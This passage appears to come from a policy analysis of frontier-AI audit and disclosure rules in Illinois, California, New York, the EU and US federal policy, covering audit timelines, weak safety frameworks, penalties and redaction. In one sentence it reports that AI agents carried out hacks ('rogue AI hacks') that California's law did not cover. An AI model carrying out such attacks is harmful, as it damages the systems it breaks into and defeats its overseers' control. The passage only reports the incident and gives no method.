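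| Conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them | Shares, past jobs and other contracts |
| The method and the kind of information reviewed | Whether the auditor tested anything or only read documents |
| The lead auditor's signature | Who can answer questions about the conclusion |

This list is good, and it covers the points where *Audit Cards* found disclosure weakest, such as access and conflicts of interest, better than many voluntary reports do. It leaves out the model versions, the period covered and the changes that would make the result obsolete, all of which an auditor can add in half a page.

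### One audit cycle

The timeline below is for a hypothetical developer that already qualifies as large. The Act sets some of the dates, and the developer and its auditor choose the others.

| Date | What happens | Who sets the date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | The developer must have a disclosure statement on file, with its owners and contact details | The Act |
| Autumn 2027 | The developer runs a trial audit and chooses an auditor | The developer |
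| 1 January 2028 | The duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor each year begin | The Act |
| April to August 2028 | The auditor examines whether the developer has followed its framework since January | The contract |
| 2 October 2028 | The developer receives the signed report | The contract |
| 1 November 2028 | Last day to publish a summary and a redacted report, and to send the redacted report to the state | The Act, 30 days after receipt |
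| 2029 | The developer hires an auditor for the next audit | The Act |
| 30 June 2035 | Last day the developer must keep the unredacted report, if it withdrew the model on 30 June 2030 | The Act, five years after withdrawal |

A developer that later qualifies as a large developer under the law has 90 days before its audit duty begins. For example, if its revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029 and its audit duty begins on 1 April.

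Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit, which they think would expose problems before the law requires an audit. The auditor could also discover which records don't exist, which matters because a developer can't create approvals months after it should have recorded them.

The weak point in this timeline is 2 October, because the Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. It requires the developer to hire an auditor each year, but the 30 days to publish start only when the developer receives the report. A developer that disliked a draft could keep asking for corrections well into 2029 without missing a publication deadline. The contract should therefore set a delivery date, and the developer should announce that date when it hires the auditor, so that outsiders notice if no report appears.

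### How a weak framework can pass

The auditor checks whether the developer kept the promises in its framework. The law firm Akerman likewise describes the audit's purpose as finding out whether developers follow their stated protocols. The Act sets the topics that the promises in the framework must cover, but the developer decides how demanding those promises are.

Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that could help a trained biologist make a known pathogen, and to test for this every month. Its competitor promises to hold back a model only if it could guide a complete beginner through the whole process, and to test once a year. Both then build a model that could help the biologist but not the beginner. The competitor can release its model and get a clean audit. The first developer holds its model back but misses one of its 12 monthly tests, so its auditor may report a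 deviation. Anyone who compared only the audit summaries would trust the competitor more, even if it had released a model that could help a biologist make a pathogen.

The penalties make this worse. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers will see that promising less lowers the risk. The White House accord has the same flaw, since an outsider checks only whether controls work as the company intended.

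There are some limits on how developers set their own danger thresholds. The framework is public, so researchers and journalists can compare it with others. The developer has to describe how it uses national and international standards, review the framework every year, and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, such as doubling a threshold. The legislature also had a good reason not to write the thresholds itself, since nobody knows what the right ones will be in 2028.

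These limits depend on someone reading the framework critically, and the Act doesn't assign that task to the auditor. Even the report's recommendations are about complying better with Section 10. A developer that wants a more informative audit can pay the auditor to compare the framework with a named standard and publish the result.

### Penalties and misleading statements

Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the audit duty, by bringing a civil action. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report a serious incident, breaks its own framework or makes a forbidden statement. Customers and victims cannot sue under the Act.

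These sums are small for the companies concerned. For a developer that only just qualifies, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. It may be less than the price of a thorough audit, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more. Most developers would probably care more about the bad publicity than the fine. A developer also has a financial reason to prefer a lenient auditor, because an honest report that it broke its own framework could give the Attorney General initial evidence for a case.

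The ban on misleading statements is the most relevant rule for reporting audit status. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith and reasonable at the time are exempt.

After a clean audit in 2028, a developer might be tempted to announce that "independent auditors have confirmed our models are safe". The auditor would have confirmed only that the developer substantially complied with Section 10, so the announcement could well be illegal. A more accurate version would be:

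> Example Audit Ltd found that we substantially complied with Section 10 of the Illinois Act between January and August 2028. It did not judge whether our risk thresholds are strict enough. The redacted report is on our website.

The ban doesn't cover false claims about ordinary matters, such as an audit of how the company protects customer data. Those claims still fall under general consumer protection law, which the FTC used against TRUSTe.

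### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and Illinois copied most of it. The California law's main section, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. Each time the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, its transparency report must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

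A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by reporting that it used none. It could also write "we consulted external experts throughout development", which might describe six months of hostile testing or two phone calls. Nothing in the section specifies how much detail "extent" requires. A useful summary would give the evaluators' names, the model version, the dates, their access and whether the developer could edit their findings. For example:

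> Two outside firms tested version 3 for three weeks in May. One tried to get help with biological weapons from a copy of the model without safeguards. The other tried to reach the weights from a staff laptop. We could remove confidential information from both reports. Nobody outside the company has audited our compliance with our framework.

Developers are most likely to leave out the last sentence. SB 53 doesn't require it, but a regulator who read only the first three sentences could easily assume that someone had done such an audit.

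New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The legislature rewrote it to follow California's law, and the amending text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same wording as California's law on the involvement of third-party evaluators. The two states' frameworks and transparency reports are very close, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. A developer that writes one framework for both states should follow New York's wording.

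Readers should also check the date of any summary of the New York law. Levi and colleagues give its threshold as 100 deaths or injuries, the figure in the earlier version. The current threshold is 50, as in the other two states.

New York has a new office in its Department of Financial Services to receive reports, and the state's fines match those in Illinois. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, even for repeat offenses, according to Counsel Stack's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*.

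New York and California both considered requiring audits but dropped the idea. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the original New York bill would have made large developers hire third-party auditors. A mid-2025 version of California's SB 53 included annual audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Illinois is starting two years earlier than that version would have.

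ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust third-party verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counters that mandatory transparency is the right place to start when technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

ARI has the better case on most of what a developer discloses, because an outsider can't tell from a transparency report whether internal tests were any good. Audit status is an exception. If a developer falsely claims that a named firm tested its model, that firm can quickly contradict the claim, unless a confidentiality agreement prevents it. A disclosure law can therefore work quite well for audit status, provided that regulators require developers to name their auditors.

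Incident disclosure laws cover less than they appear to. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to the attack by OpenAI's agents. State Senator Scott Wiener thinks California made a mistake by vetoing a broader bill and settling for this one. Illinois and New York also define reportable incidents narrowly. In both states, the theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's most valuable model and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer could have no duty to report the theft under those provisions.

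California's existing laws on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, don't require any developer to hire one, but the state may soon go further. Legislators introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly endorses the bill, subject to some technical repairs, as bringing SB 53 closer to what it should have been. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a proposal to station independent safety auditors inside the leading developers.

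### Does redaction defeat the purpose?

All three states let developers redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

Suppose an Illinois auditor samples 60 accounts that can reach a model's weights and finds that 14 had no approval. The report names the server and explains how someone could use the accounts to copy the weights. By publication day, the developer has closed 12 of the 14 unapproved accounts.

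| What the developer removes | What readers can still learn |
|---|---|
| The server's name and the method of attack | 14 of 60 accounts lacked approval, and two are still open |
| The numbers as well | The developer has an access problem of unknown size |
| The whole finding | The report contained something about cybersecurity |

The redacted version omits almost nothing that a customer or regulator needs, and publishing the missing details would help a thief. Some redaction also improves the audit, because a developer that feared full publication would show the auditor as little as possible. The public still gets the overall conclusion, the method and the auditors' names.

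The developer chooses between the three versions. The Act allows only redactions that are "necessary", so the third would probably break the law, but someone, most obviously the Attorney General, would have to prove it. The Attorney General receives the same redacted copy as everyone else, and even when state officials ask for the report, the Act gives them access "with redactions". The auditor knows what is missing but may be bound by confidentiality, and may not want to risk losing next year's contract.

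California's vetoed SB 1047 would have handled this better. It would have required developers to show the Attorney General the unredacted report on request, according to LegiPlex. Developers can fairly object that a state office holding details of every leading company's unrepaired weaknesses would be a tempting target for hackers. Public records requests are less of a worry, because the Illinois Act already exempts any unredacted audit report that reaches the state. That exemption suggests that legislators expected officials to see an unredacted report occasionally, perhaps during a lawsuit, but the Act doesn't create a routine way to get one.

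Redacting the public copy of an audit report doesn't defeat the purpose of the audit, but redacting the regulator's copy largely does, because the official who enforces the law then has to trust the company's judgement about what to hide. A modest amendment would let the Attorney General's staff read the full report at the developer's office, under the same security rules as the auditor. Until then, the best substitute is a statement from the auditor on whether the redactions change the conclusion.

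### The EU's code of practice

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says that California's transparency reports are public, while the EU's AI Act has developers disclose directly to regulators. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the EU presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American states'. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Those that don't sign it must show compliance another way.

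The code's safety and security chapter calls for independent outside evaluators to test these models, unless the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or the developer made a proper effort to find qualified evaluators and failed. The chapter also lists outside security reviews as one way for developers to check that their protections work.

The developer then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these rules. The report must include any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers. The developer must also explain its choice of outside evaluator or, if none took part, justify how it met the conditions for an exception. The public may see only a summary, with sensitive parts removed.

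This is stricter than California's rule, because a developer that avoided outside testing has to defend the decision to someone who can ask questions. But the second exception is easy to use while qualified evaluators are scarce. The AI Office was still consulting on evaluators' qualifications in June 2026, and until it decides, a developer can plausibly claim it found nobody suitable. The AI Office should ask for a list of the evaluators the developer approached and the terms it offered them.

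The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A €15 million fine is many times the most Illinois can charge for a first violation.

Companies that sell AI products may care more about the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act's current consolidated text gives the dates now in force. Many sellers of high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own compliance, so the EU's CE mark on a recruitment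 tool doesn't show that an outsider has examined it. Medical devices more often need assessment by an outside body, so the clinic company should find out early whether its assistant counts as one.

### The US federal position

No federal law requires an audit like the one in Illinois. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI safety that set up what Latham & Watkins calls a voluntary government review process for new frontier models.

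The government has not published the testing framework for these reviews, and critics object to the secrecy. Some secrecy is sensible, because developers could train a model to pass test questions they had seen. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish the risk categories, the passing standard and what happens to a model that fails. Until it does, a developer that tells a customer "the federal government has reviewed our model" is reporting only that a review took place. The developer should add that the review was voluntary and that the criteria are not public.

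Illinois's emergency management agency can designate a federal law or guidance document, and a developer that follows it will count as complying with the Illinois Act. One condition is that the federal law or document must require independent third-party audits at least as strict as the state's, so a voluntary review doesn't qualify. New York's equivalent provision applies only to incident reports.

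The VET AI Act, first introduced in Congress in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators of AI systems, which could help auditors agree on methods. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would make developers of the most advanced models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Neither bill would create an annual audit by an independent firm. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

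Akerman reports that Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state House, would have preferred federal action. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, according to Levi and colleagues. A developer should still prepare for January 2028, because it will need most of the same records for any federal audit that replaces the state's.

### Reporting duties side by side

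| Jurisdiction | Who must report | What they report about audits | To whom | What the public sees | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue over $500 million | The full result of an annual independent audit, and how far evaluators were involved in testing each new model | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | A summary and a redacted audit report; a transparency report for each model | Act in force 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
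| California (SB 53) | The same | How far third-party evaluators were involved; no audit required | The public, through the developer's website; the Office of Emergency Services gets summaries of internal risks | The framework and transparency reports, with redactions | 1 January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | The same | The same as California | The public, through the developer's website; an office in the Department of Financial Services gets summaries of internal risks | The framework and transparency reports, with redactions | 1 January 2027 |
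| European Union (code of practice) | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or a justification if no evaluator took part | The AI Office | At most a summary in many cases | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| US federal government | Nobody; review is voluntary | Nothing required | The government, if the developer takes part | Not the testing framework | Order signed 2 June 2026 |
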